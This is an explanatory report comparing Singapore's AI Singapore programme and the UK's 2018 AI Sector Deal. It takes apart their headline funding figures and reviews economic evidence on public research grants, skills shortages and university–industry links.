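# Government AI investment programmes in the late 2010s: Singapore's national AI programme and the UK industrial strategy

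## What Singapore and the UK announced, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 and 2018 Singapore and the United Kingdom each announced a national programme of public spending on artificial intelligence (AI). Singapore's government launched AI Singapore (then written AI.SG, later also AISG) on 3 May 2017, with up to S$150 million over five years. The UK announced the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018, an agreement between government, industry and universities on a package of up to £950 million. The deal was part of the Industrial Strategy, the economic plan that Theresa May's government had published in November 2017.

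AI Singapore is an organisation with a budget and management, while the UK's Sector Deal was a list of commitments divided among ministries, funding bodies, universities and companies. This difference matters for any comparison of the two.

### Why AI got money of its own

Both governments already funded computing research through their ordinary science budgets. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* reports £83 million in 159 existing AI grants from a single public funder. Around 2017, the two governments began announcing named programmes specifically for AI, each with a stated amount of funding.

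Singapore's officials gave their reasons for the programme in *AI.SG* (2017), an annex to the launch release from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Large collections of data, much more powerful computers and new learning algorithms had set off a worldwide race to hire researchers and engineers. The officials thought Singapore could still build niches for itself if it moved quickly. But the people and equipment were expensive, and most Singapore companies could not afford their own AI programme or assemble the mix of specialists it needed. A national programme would therefore pool the people and equipment.

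UK ministers similarly worried that others would take the advantage if the country chose to "wait and see", as they wrote in the foreword to the deal. The consultancy PwC had forecast that AI could add 10% to UK GDP by 2030, but only if adoption was widespread, a condition given in the notes to the UK government's press release, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018). The country was also short of trained people, and one university was turning away 13 viable candidates for every master's place in AI.

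### Singapore

Singapore's government sets its research spending in five-year plans. The Prime Minister chairs the council that oversees them, and the National Research Foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office since 2006, does the council's policy work. The foundation says it also funds strategic programmes. The plan for 2016 to 2020 came to S$19 billion. *S'pore sets record $19 billion for R&D on science & technology*, in The Nation, put this at about S$4 billion a year, or 1% of GDP.

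The Singapore government's *Research Innovation Enterprise 2020 Plan* allocated the most money, S$4.0 billion, to health and biomedical science. It had no separate budget line for AI, and the area closest to AI, services and the digital economy, received the least, S$0.4 billion. The government also left S$2.5 billion, called White Space, unassigned for needs and opportunities that might come up during the plan's five years.

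Much of this money goes out as grants, which in Singapore come from several bodies. Under the 2016 plan, the National Research Foundation offered individual researchers up to S$3 million over five years. The Ministry of Education paid for university research, partly through core funding that each university divided internally and partly through competitions, the largest of them for programmes of S$5 million to S$25 million. The Ministry of Health had a medical research council. The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), which runs public research institutes, shared a fund for industry-oriented research with the Economic Development Board. The government aimed to award 40% of public research funding by competition, up from 20% under the previous plan.

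Some schemes also involve co-investment, or matched funding, where companies and other partners contribute money or staff time alongside the public grant. Part of a digital technology research centre's public funding could depend, dollar for dollar, on what the centre raised from industry.

AI Singapore grew out of two pieces of general economic planning. The first was Smart Nation, the government's long-running effort to use digital technology in public services, business and daily life. The second was the work of the Committee on the Future Economy, a 30-member body that the government convened in January 2016 to rethink economic strategy for the coming decade. The committee took ideas from more than 9,000 people and reported in February 2017 with seven strategies, the fourth of which was to build strong digital capabilities. Its summary of that strategy highlighted data analytics and cybersecurity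 but did not mention AI (Committee on the Future Economy, 2017). Lee Hsien Loong, then Prime Minister, accepted all seven strategies and added that the government needed "the courage to cut losses" on schemes that were making no progress.

Three months later, at a technology conference, Yaacob Ibrahim, in *Speech by Dr Yaacob Ibrahim, Minister for Communications and Information* (2017), announced AI Singapore as part of a growth strategy for the digital economy. The same speech introduced a Singapore Data Science Consortium, in which three universities and A*STAR would help companies take up data science. For AI Singapore itself there were six partner bodies:

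- the National Research Foundation, which would supply the money
- the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, part of the Prime Minister's Office
- the Economic Development Board, which attracts foreign investment
- IMDA, which regulates and promotes the digital and media industries
- SGInnovate, a government-owned company that backs start-ups built on scientific research
- Integrated Health Information Systems, which ran information technology for public healthcare

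A committee of researchers, officials and industry experts would oversee operations. Ho Teck Hua, a deputy president of the National University of Singapore, became executive chairman.

One of the programme's three objectives was to use AI on major challenges for society and industry, such as moving more traffic through the city at peak hours or coping with the healthcare demands of an ageing population. Ho promised a series of "Grand Challenges" for this purpose. The UK government used the same phrase a few months later for something much broader.

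It would also invest in deep research capability. IMDA's examples include "explainable" AI (systems whose reasons a person can follow), systems that learn in a more human way, new computing architectures, and cognitive science. The National Research Foundation would use its existing fellowships for this work, and local specialists would train by taking part in it.

The remaining objective was to get industry to adopt AI. AI Singapore would work with companies to raise productivity, create products and bring research out of the laboratory, starting with finance, healthcare and city management. The government set a target of 100 AI projects and proofs of concept (small trials to test whether an idea works) for real users. To support these objectives, the programme would offer shared facilities, including open-source software tools, anonymised datasets and high-performance computing.

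### The United Kingdom

Public money reaches UK university research by two routes, through a system called dual support. The UK government's *Dual Funding Structure for Research in the UK* describes how it worked before 2018. Universities received block grants, lump sums that depended on assessments of their research quality. Researchers also competed for project grants from research councils, public bodies that each fund research in a group of subjects and choose among proposals with help from expert reviewers.

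The system still exists, but since 2018 most of it has been part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which has nine councils. Seven are research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose subjects include AI. According to UKRI's *Our organisation*, Research England handles block grants and Innovate UK supports businesses. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own bodies for block grants.

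In the financial year 2022 to 2023, UKRI spent £2,204 million on block funding for English institutions, 26% of its budget, and £1,514 million on research and development grants, according to UKRI's *How we're funded and how we allocate our funding*. The following year it assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) puts the mean grant at £0.5 million.

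Ministers decide UKRI's total budget and how much each council gets, according to UKRI's *Our budget*. They do not normally pick projects. The Academy of Medical Sciences notes that ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle when they direct UKRI on how to use its money. Under that principle, researchers, not ministers, should judge individual research proposals.

The UK government started the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund in 2017, and a good part of the country's support for AI came through it. The government first chose a problem, and the Treasury had to approve a business case for it. Companies and researchers then competed for money to work on the problem together.

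The UK's AI programme took shape over about 15 months. In January 2017 the government named AI as a promising sector in a consultation paper on industrial strategy, and in March it announced an independent review. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led the review and published it on 15 October. Their 18 recommendations covered skills, uptake of AI by organisations, access to data, and research. One was that the Alan Turing Institute, then the national institute for data science, should also become the national institute for AI. The UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) already presented the recommendations as material for a deal with the sector.

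The white paper, the UK government's *Industrial Strategy* (2017), came out on 27 November. Its purpose was to raise productivity across the whole economy, and AI was only a part of it. The government grouped its policies under five "foundations" of productivity, namely ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places. It also set four Grand Challenges, which it described as global trends that the country had to embrace:

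- AI and data
- clean growth
- the future of mobility
- the ageing society

The strategy supported particular industries through Sector Deals, in which the government would commit to policies and money and an industry would commit to co-investment. The first four sectors were AI, construction, life sciences and car-making, according to the UK government's *Government unveils Industrial Strategy to boost productivity and earning power* (2017). In the same announcement, the government added £725 million over three years to the Challenge Fund, for all subjects, not only AI.

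Five months later two ministers, Greg Clark and Matt Hancock, announced the AI Sector Deal. More than 50 companies and organisations had contributed to it. Part of the £0.95 billion came from existing budgets. The UK government arranged the commitments by foundation, and the main ones were these:

- **Ideas:** £93 million from the Challenge Fund for robotics and AI in extreme environments such as nuclear sites and deep mines, with £69 million from industry beside it, and up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance.
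- **People:** at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025, new Turing Fellowships for leading researchers, and a doubling of visas for exceptional talent to 2,000 a year across science, technology and the arts.
- **Infrastructure:** more public data in a form suitable for machine learning, and work on data trusts, which are arrangements for organisations to share data under agreed rights and responsibilities.
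- **Business environment:** an AI Council of leading figures from industry and universities, an Office for Artificial Intelligence inside government to implement the deal, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on safe and ethical use.
- **Places:** £21 million over four years to turn Tech City UK, a support body for technology companies, into a national network called Tech Nation.

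In May 2019 the UK government published an update, *AI Sector Deal - one year on*. By then the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation existed, and the AI Council had a chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, but had not yet met. The original timetable had put its first meeting in the second quarter of 2018, and the government now promised one by summer 2019.

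Other parts of the UK programme were further along. The government had announced 16 doctoral training centres to produce 1,000 new PhDs over five years, and the first 200 students were about to start. It had put £50 million into five centres for AI in medical imaging and the study of tissue samples. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation, had finished three data trust pilots, on illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots covered only the scoping and design of a trust.

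The UK government later moved the Industrial Strategy into a new Plan for Growth. It has withdrawn the one-year update and now refers readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025.

The table sets the two announcements side by side.

| | AI Singapore | AI Sector Deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 3 May 2017 | 26 April 2018 |
| Announced sum | Up to S$150 million | Up to £0.95 billion |
| Period | Five years | No single period; commitments had separate dates, some as late as 2025 |
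| Lead body | National Research Foundation as funder, with five partner bodies | Office for Artificial Intelligence, reporting to the AI Council |
| Main instruments | AI projects with companies, research funding and fellowships, grand challenges, shared tools and computing | Challenge Fund competitions, PhD places and fellowships, visas, data-sharing pilots, new advisory and delivery bodies |

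## How to read a headline funding figure

At the exchange rates of the time, the UK's announced £0.95 billion was about eleven times Singapore's S$150 million. Much of that gap comes from what each government chose to count. The UK total includes both public and private money and both new and old grants, and some of it was for related subjects rather than AI itself. Singapore's figure is the most that one public funder might give to one programme.

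A reader can take any figure of this kind apart in the same way:

1. Separate public money from private money. Then divide the private part into co-investment and investments that companies or funds make for their own profit.
2. Separate new money from existing money. New money is funding that was not in an approved budget before the announcement. A phrase such as "newly allocated" can cover money that ministers announced months earlier.
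3. Separate ceilings from commitments. "Up to" marks a maximum and "over" a minimum, while "anticipated" and "estimated" mark forecasts.
4. Separate AI from general spending, such as computing lessons in schools or supercomputers that serve every science.
5. Divide what remains by the number of years, and then by population and GDP.

The parts should also add up to the whole. If they don't, the government has left something off the list or counted something twice.

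### The UK's £945 million

In the deal, the UK government promised "up to £603 million in newly allocated funding" from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets, for a total of up to £945 million. Ministers rounded this to £0.95 billion in the deal and to £1 billion at the top of the press release. Rounding up to £1 billion added £55 million, more than the government was offering for AI in services and for public-sector technology combined.

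In the press release, the UK government also split the new money into "more than £300 million" of government funding for AI research and "almost £300 million" of private investment. So public money made up roughly £650 million of the £945 million, and about half of that was already in existing budgets.

Neither document has a breakdown of the two totals. The table below is a reconstruction from the individual commitments, not an official account.

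| Commitment | Government | Companies and investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctoral training centres | £100m | £60m (estimated) |
| Robotics and AI in extreme environments | £93m | £69m |
| Computing education in schools | £84m | – |
| AI in services such as law and insurance | up to £20m | up to £12m (anticipated) |
| GovTech Fund, for technology in public services | £20m | – |
| Chrysalix, a Canadian venture capital firm | – | up to £110m |
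| Global Brain, a Japanese venture capital firm | – | £35m |
| Newly allocated: £603m | £317m | £286m |
| Research council funding for data science and AI | £300m | – |
| Research council funding for the Alan Turing Institute | £42m | – |
| Existing budgets: £342m | £342m | – |

The items match both totals to the nearest million. That alone is weak evidence, because the deal contains dozens of amounts and other combinations could also reach £603 million. But these items also reproduce the split in the press release, with £317 million a little over £300 million and £286 million a little under, so this is probably close to the calculation officials made. The government also counted universities among the contributors to the £603 million, though the deal gives no separate amount for them.

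The table excludes the £83 million in existing AI grants because it is probably already part of the £300 million. The research council EPSRC filed those grants under "Artificial Intelligence Technologies", a narrower heading than data science and AI. Counting them separately would also bring existing money to £425 million, well above the stated maximum.

Some smaller figures also overlap. The £84 million for computing education appears to be part of a £406 million package for maths, digital and technical skills. Astroscale, a Japanese company that planned to clean up space debris from a UK base, was to receive £4 million of the £93 million for robotics. The robotics and services money, £113 million in total, belonged to the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, so adding the deal to the fund's £1.7 billion counts that money twice.

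Several amounts in the deal seem to be outside its total, including £21 million for Tech Nation, £30 million from the Alan Turing Institute's partners and a £210 million programme on early diagnosis of disease, only part of which was for AI. BT's £29 million research centre in Belfast doesn't fit within the total either, though it's not obvious why the government would count Global Brain's plans and not BT's.

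A further £250 million, for connected and autonomous vehicles, caused more confusion. National Technology News' *UK seals £1bn AI deal* attributed most of the £342 million to vehicles. The deal's wording is easy to misread, because the sentence that gives the two totals adds "alongside £250 million for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles". The vehicle money is separate from those totals, since the research council lines alone account for the full £342 million of existing money. A reader who wants to include vehicles should start from £1,195 million, the sum of the two totals and the vehicle money.

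#### How much of it was new

Three of the five public items listed as "newly allocated" were at least five months old when ministers announced the deal. The government had included the £20 million for services and the £20 million GovTech Fund in its November 2017 white paper, and the £84 million for computing education in that autumn's Budget. UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the deal repeated several earlier measures.

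Without those three items, which total £124 million, £193 million remains for doctoral centres and robotics. The amount of strictly new money may have been lower still, because the robotics programme drew on a fund that had existed since 2017. "Newly allocated" seems to have meant roughly "allocated since last autumn".

#### Whose private money it was

About half of the £286 million (£145 million) was investment that two venture capital firms expected to make. Chrysalix planned to invest 40 to 60% of a $250 million fund through a new European headquarters in the UK. The top of that range, $150 million, was worth about £107 million, so the press release's "up to £110 million" is the most the firm might invest. Some of the money invested through the UK office could also have gone to companies elsewhere in Europe. Global Brain's £35 million was for UK start-ups, but the firm's interests included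 blockchain as well as AI and robotics.

The other £141 million was co-investment tied to three public programmes that were receiving £213 million from the government. That is 66p of co-investment for each public pound. It shows that companies agreed to take part, but not that the grants changed what they did.

RCR Wireless News' *Brexit-bound UK follows EU with its own £1bn AI stimulus* missed this distinction when it reported £300 million of private investment "from 50 technology firms". The government had written only that more than 50 companies and organisations contributed to developing the deal, which could mean either advice or money. The same article rounded the existing money up from £342 million to £400 million so that the parts would add up to the £1 billion in the headline.

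#### What was firm, and what was for AI

Both totals in the deal begin with "up to". The £12 million from industry for AI in services was "anticipated", and the £60 million for doctoral students was "estimated". The government's £20 million for services still depended on the Treasury approving a business case.

A year later, the amounts for named projects were much smaller. The Creative Industries' *AI Sector Deal one year on* (2019) lists £3 million for three research projects on AI in insurance and law. It also lists another maximum figure, up to £79 million for new AI programmes in engineering, urban planning and healthcare. Anyone adding up successive announcements needs to know whether the original £945 million included that £79 million. It probably didn't, because nothing in the deal corresponds to it.

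The press release described the new public money as funding "for AI research", which was too broad if the reconstruction is right. Training schoolteachers to teach computing is not AI research, and the GovTech Fund was for any technology that could improve a public service. Without those two items, the £317 million falls to £213 million, which still includes robotics, a technology the government called complementary to AI. The £300 million of existing research funding also covers more than AI, because data science includes a lot of statistics that few people would call AI.

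The reductions look like this:

| What the figure includes | Amount | Share of headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the headline | £945m | 100% |
| Public money only | £659m | 70% |
| Newly allocated public money | £317m | 34% |
| The same, for AI and robotics research and training | £213m | 23% |
| The same, without money announced in November 2017 | £193m | 20% |

None of this makes the headline false. The government disclosed the split between new and existing money in the deal's executive summary, and the existing £342 million did support researchers. But the bottom of the table is a better starting point for working out what changed in April 2018, while the figures nearer the top are more useful for judging how much the UK was spending on AI.

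Converting any of these amounts to an annual rate requires assuming a period. The computing programme was to last four years, Global Brain's investments were planned over five, and the target for PhD places was for 2025. Spread over five years, the newly allocated public money comes to about £63 million a year, and all the public money to about £132 million. Over seven years, the newly allocated money falls to £45 million a year.

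### Singapore's S$150 million

Singapore's announcement is easier to interpret. IMDA gave one sum from one source, which comes to at most S$30 million a year. The sum includes no private money, so any company contributions to joint projects were additional.

The S$150 million for AI Singapore was probably not new money, although the decision in May 2017 to spend it on AI was new. Iswaran (2019), in *Response by Minister S Iswaran at the Committee of Supply Debate*, used AI Singapore's grand challenges as an example of spending on services and the digital economy under the 2016 to 2020 research plan. At least part of AI Singapore's budget therefore came from the S$19 billion that the government had set aside for that plan before the programme existed. The S$150 million was about 0.8% of that total.

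Singapore's AI funding is hard to total because its government has announced at least eight further sums that touch on AI since 2017, under labels that keep changing. Adding them all to the original S$150 million gives nearly S$3.9 billion, which is far too high.

| Announced | Sum | Purpose | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2017 | up to S$150m | AI Singapore | Probably inside the S$500m of November 2019 |
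| Early March 2019 | S$300m | Services and digital economy research | Inside the S$540m |
| Late March 2019 | S$540m | AI, robotics, supercomputing and cyber security | Contains the S$300m |
| November 2019 | over S$500m | AI-related activities | Restates earlier commitments |
| November 2021 | S$180m | AI research | On top of the S$500m |
| October 2022 | US$50m | AI apprenticeships and fellowships | Unclear |
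| February 2024 | over S$1bn | Computing, talent and industry | Mostly separate from the research money |
| January 2026 | over S$1bn | Public AI research, 2025 to 2030 | Partial overlap with 2024 possible |
| By June 2026 | S$120m | AI for science | Unclear; may be inside the 2026 sum |

#### The S$500 million

The 2019 figures are the most confusing. In early March, Iswaran announced S$300 million for digital economy research. Later that month, the government again increased the digital part of its research plan. The Nation's *$540m boost for digital research, innovation* put the increase at S$540 million and the new total for fields like AI, robotics and supercomputers at S$900 million. A Bloomberg report carried in ICT Business' *SoftBank Turns to AI After Divesting Nvidia Shares* put the increase at S$500 million, including Iswaran's S$300 million. OpenGov Asia also listed cyber security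 among the purposes.

In a November 2019 speech, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore FinTech Festival*, the deputy prime minister said the government had committed over S$500 million to "activities related to AI" under the same plan (Heng, 2019). The figure could be the AI portion of the S$900 million, or the March increase under a narrower name. If it was the March increase, some of it was for robots and cyber security, and the amount for AI was lower than the figure he gave.

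The S$500 million probably also includes AI Singapore's S$150 million. Two years later, Heng (2021), in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore Fintech Festival*, called the S$500 million the amount "committed so far", and a running total ought to include the national programme. But AI Singapore was only one part of that total. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* attributed the entire S$500 million to AI Singapore, which would make the programme more than three times its announced budget.

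#### The S$180 million

*Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021), from what is now Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), placed the S$180 million under the 2021 to 2025 research plan, "on top of" the S$500 million under the previous plan. On a first reading, then, the two amounts came from different budgets and add up to S$680 million.

The account had changed by 2026, when *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee Li Ying, The Straits Times) described a first tranche of "over $500 million" from 2019 to 2023, under both research plans. If this tranche includes the 2021 increase, that is an odd way to describe S$680 million. The government may have spent less than it had committed, or someone may have reused an old phrase. The safe reading is a range of S$500 million to S$680 million.

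A 2022 speech fits that range, but all its figures are in US dollars. Heng (2022), in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Opening of the Singapore Week*, put AI research spending over the previous five years at more than US$450 million, roughly S$600 million. The speech gave the 2021 to 2025 research plan as US$19 billion, which was S$25 billion in local currency. The previous plan had been S$19 billion, so the two are easy to confuse.

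#### The two sums of S$1 billion

Singapore has also announced "over S$1 billion" for AI twice. The money in the 2024 Budget was for computing, talent and industry over five years, according to MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024). Up to S$500 million was for high-performance computing, which is easy to confuse with the S$500 million for research. PwC's Budget summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed the S$1 billion separately from a S$3 billion increase in the research plan, which suggests the S$1 billion didn't come from the research budget.

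The second S$1 billion is for public research from 2025 to 2030. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) describes it as "additional", but Lee reported that the government would draw it from the 2025 and 2030 research plans, so it may add to AI funding without adding to the research budget. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), Teo counted a visiting professorship scheme towards this sum, though the government had launched it in 2024 as part of the earlier package. The two sums may therefore overlap, but a scheme with eight professors can account for only a small part of either.

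A further S$120 million supports the use of AI in other sciences. MDDI's *Further S$120M investment in "AI for Science"* describes this as a new investment. It could be part of the S$1 billion for research or an addition to it. The first eight projects started in June 2026, according to National Research Foundation Singapore's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026).

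Outsiders can't settle such questions from the accounts. In February 2026 He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the research money between fundamental research, applied research and talent. MDDI (2026) replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", because it wanted to be able to respond to new opportunities. This reason has some merit, since nobody in 2019 could have drawn up a sensible AI budget for 2023. But without those allocations, parliament can't compare the plan with what the government spends.

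Singapore's commitments to public AI research from 2017 to 2030 total between S$1.5 billion and S$1.7 billion once likely duplicates are removed. The 2024 package for computing, talent and industry adds about S$1 billion.

This also changes how fast the funding appears to have grown. Funding for all AI-related activities roughly doubled, from about S$100 million a year (S$500 million in total) to S$200 million a year under the 2026 plan. Starting from AI Singapore's S$30 million a year gives a nearly sevenfold increase, but that compares one programme with a whole field. The research budget grew almost as fast as AI funding. The earlier plan was worth S$19 billion, and the plan for 2026 to 2030 is worth S$37 billion, according to National Research Foundation Singapore's *Singapore unveils S$37 billion RIE2030 Plan to advance research and innovation* (2025). The S$500 million for AI was 2.6%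 of the earlier plan, and the new S$1 billion is 2.7% of the later one. AI's share of Singapore's research money therefore seems to have changed much less than the headline figures suggest, although the comparison is rough because some of the S$1 billion comes from the previous plan and both AI figures are minimums.

### Comparing countries

Other governments' announcements from the same period raise the same problems. RCR Wireless News reported a €1.5 billion AI package from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, shortly before the UK's deal. The European Commission announced €1.5 billion in the same week as the UK. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission was increasing its AI research funding to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, so that figure includes an unknown amount of existing funding. The Commission also expected its money to "trigger an additional €2.5 billion of funding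 from existing public-private partnerships", which is additional only in a loose sense because the partnerships already existed. It hoped that European governments and companies would raise €20 billion, nearly all of it from outside the Commission's own budget.

Ireland's 2019 announcement was much smaller, at €49 million. University College Cork's *Government invests €49 million in data analytics, machine learning and AI* describes the money as renewed funding for an existing research centre, within a six-year funding round for six centres.

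The next table puts these sums on a common scale. It uses rounded population and GDP figures for about 2018: 5.7 million people and S$500 billion for Singapore, 66 million and £2.1 trillion for the UK, 67 million and €2.4 trillion for France, 512 million and €16 trillion for the European Union, and 4.9 million and €330 billion for Ireland. The exchange rates are S$1.80 and €1.14 to the pound. The five-year period for the UK and France is an assumption.

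| Funding | Total | Years | Per year | Per person per year | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Singapore | up to S$150m | 5 | S$30m | £2.90 | 0.006% |
| Singapore, all AI-related research | over S$500m | 5 | S$100m | £9.70 | 0.02% |
| UK deal, newly allocated public money | £317m | 5 | £63m | £1.00 | 0.003% |
| UK deal, all public money | £659m | 5 | £132m | £2.00 | 0.006% |
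| UK deal, full headline | £945m | 5 | £189m | £2.90 | 0.009% |
| France | €1.5bn | 5 | €300m | £3.90 | 0.013% |
| European Commission | €1.5bn | 3 | €500m | £0.90 | 0.003% |
| Ireland | €49m | 6 | €8m | £1.50 | 0.002% |

AI Singapore alone could spend as much per person each year as the entire UK headline figure, which includes private investment. It had about three times as much per person as the newly allocated public money in the UK deal, and twice as much relative to GDP. When all public AI research funding is counted, Singapore's lead grows to nearly five to one per person, although its S$500 million may include some robotics and cyber security.

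France comes out ahead of the UK on every measure here, but its figure, unlike the UK's, has not been reduced to new public money. If a third of Macron's package was new public money, as in the UK, the French figure would fall to about £1.30 per person. The European Commission's row shows money available on top of national funding, since researchers in France, Ireland and, at that time, the UK could win grants from both the Commission and their own government.

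A per-person figure can make a small country's programme look larger than it is. A research team or a large computer costs about the same in Singapore as in Britain, so S$30 million a year buys about as many of them in either country, whatever the population. Heng conceded in 2021 that Singapore's investment in AI research "is not large relative to global investments in this field", and argued for concentrating it where it could make the most difference.

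In the deal, the UK government expected annual public research spending to reach £12.5 billion by 2021 to 2022, up from about £9.5 billion five years earlier. The new £63 million a year for AI was between 0.5% and 0.7% of these budgets, close to AI Singapore's 0.8% share of the Singapore plan. Singapore therefore spent more on AI relative to GDP mostly because it spent more on public research overall. In *Opening remarks by PM Lee Hsien Loong at the RIEC Press Conference*, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong (2019) thought that the UK spent about 1% of GDP on public research, the same as Singapore, but it was nearer to 0.5% by the UK government's own figures.

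## Deciding what public AI money is for

Companies spend their own money on AI when they expect a good enough return. A government that adds public money needs reason to think that companies would otherwise do too little and its money would change this. Officials usually give one or more of five reasons: research benefits people who did not pay for it, some work costs more than a single firm can raise, trained people are scarce, universities and firms fail to work together, and other countries may get ahead. Each reason holds only under certain conditions and supports a different kind of programme.

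### Research that benefits other firms

The standard economic case for public funding rests on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people or firms who did not pay for it. If a company finds a better way to train AI models, competitors can read about it or hire its engineers. The company pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit, so it will pass up some research that would be worthwhile for the country. A grant can correct this if the benefits reach others and the company would not have done the work anyway.

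Critics mostly attack the second condition. A company might take the grant and cut its own research budget by the same amount, which economists call crowding out. Crowding out is hard to detect because governments tend to fund industries with good prospects, where private research would have grown anyway.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, avoided this problem by studying defence research. Governments change military budgets mostly for military reasons, so a rise in defence research spending gives some industries more public money whether or not their prospects have improved. They used predicted changes in this spending to isolate the effect of public funding on industries in OECD countries (mostly rich ones) and on French firms. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research, and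 the extra private research raised productivity.

The effect in cash depends on how much industry and government already spend. If an industry spends £200 million of its own on research and gets £100 million from the government, another £10 million of public money would bring in £10 million to £12 million of private money.

This is good evidence that crowding out is not the normal result, but defence is unusual. A firm with a military research contract can often hope to sell the finished product to the military, which gives it a reason to invest that an ordinary AI grant does not.

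Moretti and his co-authors also found that public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Some of what Singapore or the UK pays for will therefore benefit firms elsewhere. Each country still gains from its own spending, and also benefits from research that others fund. But these spillovers weaken the case for a small country to pay for general AI research, and strengthen the case for paying people who can put the world's research to use.

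The spillover argument is also weaker for adopting AI than for inventing it. In *Funding Ideas, Not Companies*, Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2025) argue that governments can leave adoption to the market, because a firm that adopts AI keeps most of the gains and a firm that doesn't loses out to competitors. If they are right, AI Singapore had little reason to help companies adopt AI, and the UK had little reason to spend £20 million on AI in law and insurance.

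Their argument is brief and unsupported by data, and there are counterarguments. Early adopters show other firms what works, and public hospitals don't go out of business when they are slow to modernise. Still, officials who fund adoption should be able to say what other firms will learn from each project, and how.

### Costs that one firm cannot meet

Singapore's officials relied more on the argument that most local companies could not afford their own AI programme. They may well have been right, but that isn't enough to justify a subsidy, since these companies can often buy what they need from a company that has an AI team.

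Two further conditions would make the argument work. One is that no supplier offers the service commercially, perhaps because the local market is too small, so a shared public facility fills a gap. The other is that firms have worthwhile projects but can't raise money for them, because investors can't judge a new technology and young firms have no assets to offer as security.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) provides an unusually good test of the second condition. It covers more than 4,500 small firms that applied for US government energy research grants between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. On average, each competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just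 below the cut-off. These firms should have been much alike, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

Firms that won a first grant of up to $150,000 produced about 250% more patents, weighted by later citations, and had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without it. The effects were larger for younger firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), an earlier paper on the same programme, found that the first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, and that the effects were stronger for firms short of finance.

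A second grant of up to $1 million also increased patents, but had no measurable effect on employment, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants to use the cut-off method, so Howell compared winners with losers directly. That comparison would normally overstate the grant's benefits, which makes the lack of measurable growth more convincing.

Part of the reason may be who applied. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, that nearly 40% of first-round winners didn't apply for the second grant, and that these were disproportionately firms that had found venture capital. Repeat winners also benefited less, with each previous award reducing the effect of a first-round grant on patents by about 20%.

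European evidence is similar. Fuest and colleagues compared small firms that won European Union innovation grants with firms whose proposals scored well but went unfunded because the budget was too small. Winners' revenue rose by about 50% relative to the others. Some of this gain faded, but a clear difference remained three years after the projects ended. Only independent firms benefited, not subsidiaries of larger groups. The gains were concentrated in professional and scientific services rather than in information technology, which is a reason for caution about AI.

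The firms that narrowly missed funding had received an official certificate of quality. Santoleri et al. found that the certificate did not improve a firm's performance without the money, so a government can't get the same result cheaply by endorsing firms instead of funding them.

These results suggest giving small first grants to young, independent firms and limiting repeat awards. They also raise a problem with co-investment. The US energy programme did not require firms to put in their own money, whereas the UK deal promised "match funding" from industry. A matching rule keeps out firms that don't believe in their own project, but it also keeps out firms with no cash, which benefit most from a grant. Accepting staff time instead of cash could soften the rule.

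### A shortage of trained people

Both governments said they were short of AI specialists. Public money can help if the shortage comes from something it can expand, such as the number of university places, and if enough graduates then stay in the country. The UK had some evidence that a lack of places was limiting supply, since at least one university was turning away most of its viable candidates.

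Shortages also limit what other kinds of funding can do. If the number of specialists is fixed for the next few years, more money for AI projects will partly go on higher salaries for the same people, and employers will staff new projects by hiring from each other. *Industrial policies* (2025), a study by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes the similar point that industrial policy in general is less likely to work in sectors with acute skills shortages. A government in this position should probably start training people before it funds projects that need them, especially in a five-year programme, since a PhD takes three or four years.

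However, higher pay is not always a sign of waste. The first-round grants Howell studied raised average wages by about 11%. Howell and the economist J. David Brown found that much of the increase went to long-serving employees, who had apparently accepted low pay while their firms were short of cash.

A country can benefit from paying to train specialists even if some later emigrate, though emigration is the usual objection to such spending. Someone who leaves after five years has still done five years' work, and a country that trains nobody has to hire all its specialists on the world market.

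### Bringing universities and firms together

Another argument for public funding is that useful research stays in universities because firms don't know about it, or because finding partners and agreeing contracts takes too much effort. IMDA wanted Singapore to turn its research into industrial innovation more quickly, and the UK's Challenge Fund paid for joint projects. This argument justifies public money only if universities and firms would both gain from working together and a grant removes the obstacle. Otherwise, they will form partnerships just to get the grant.

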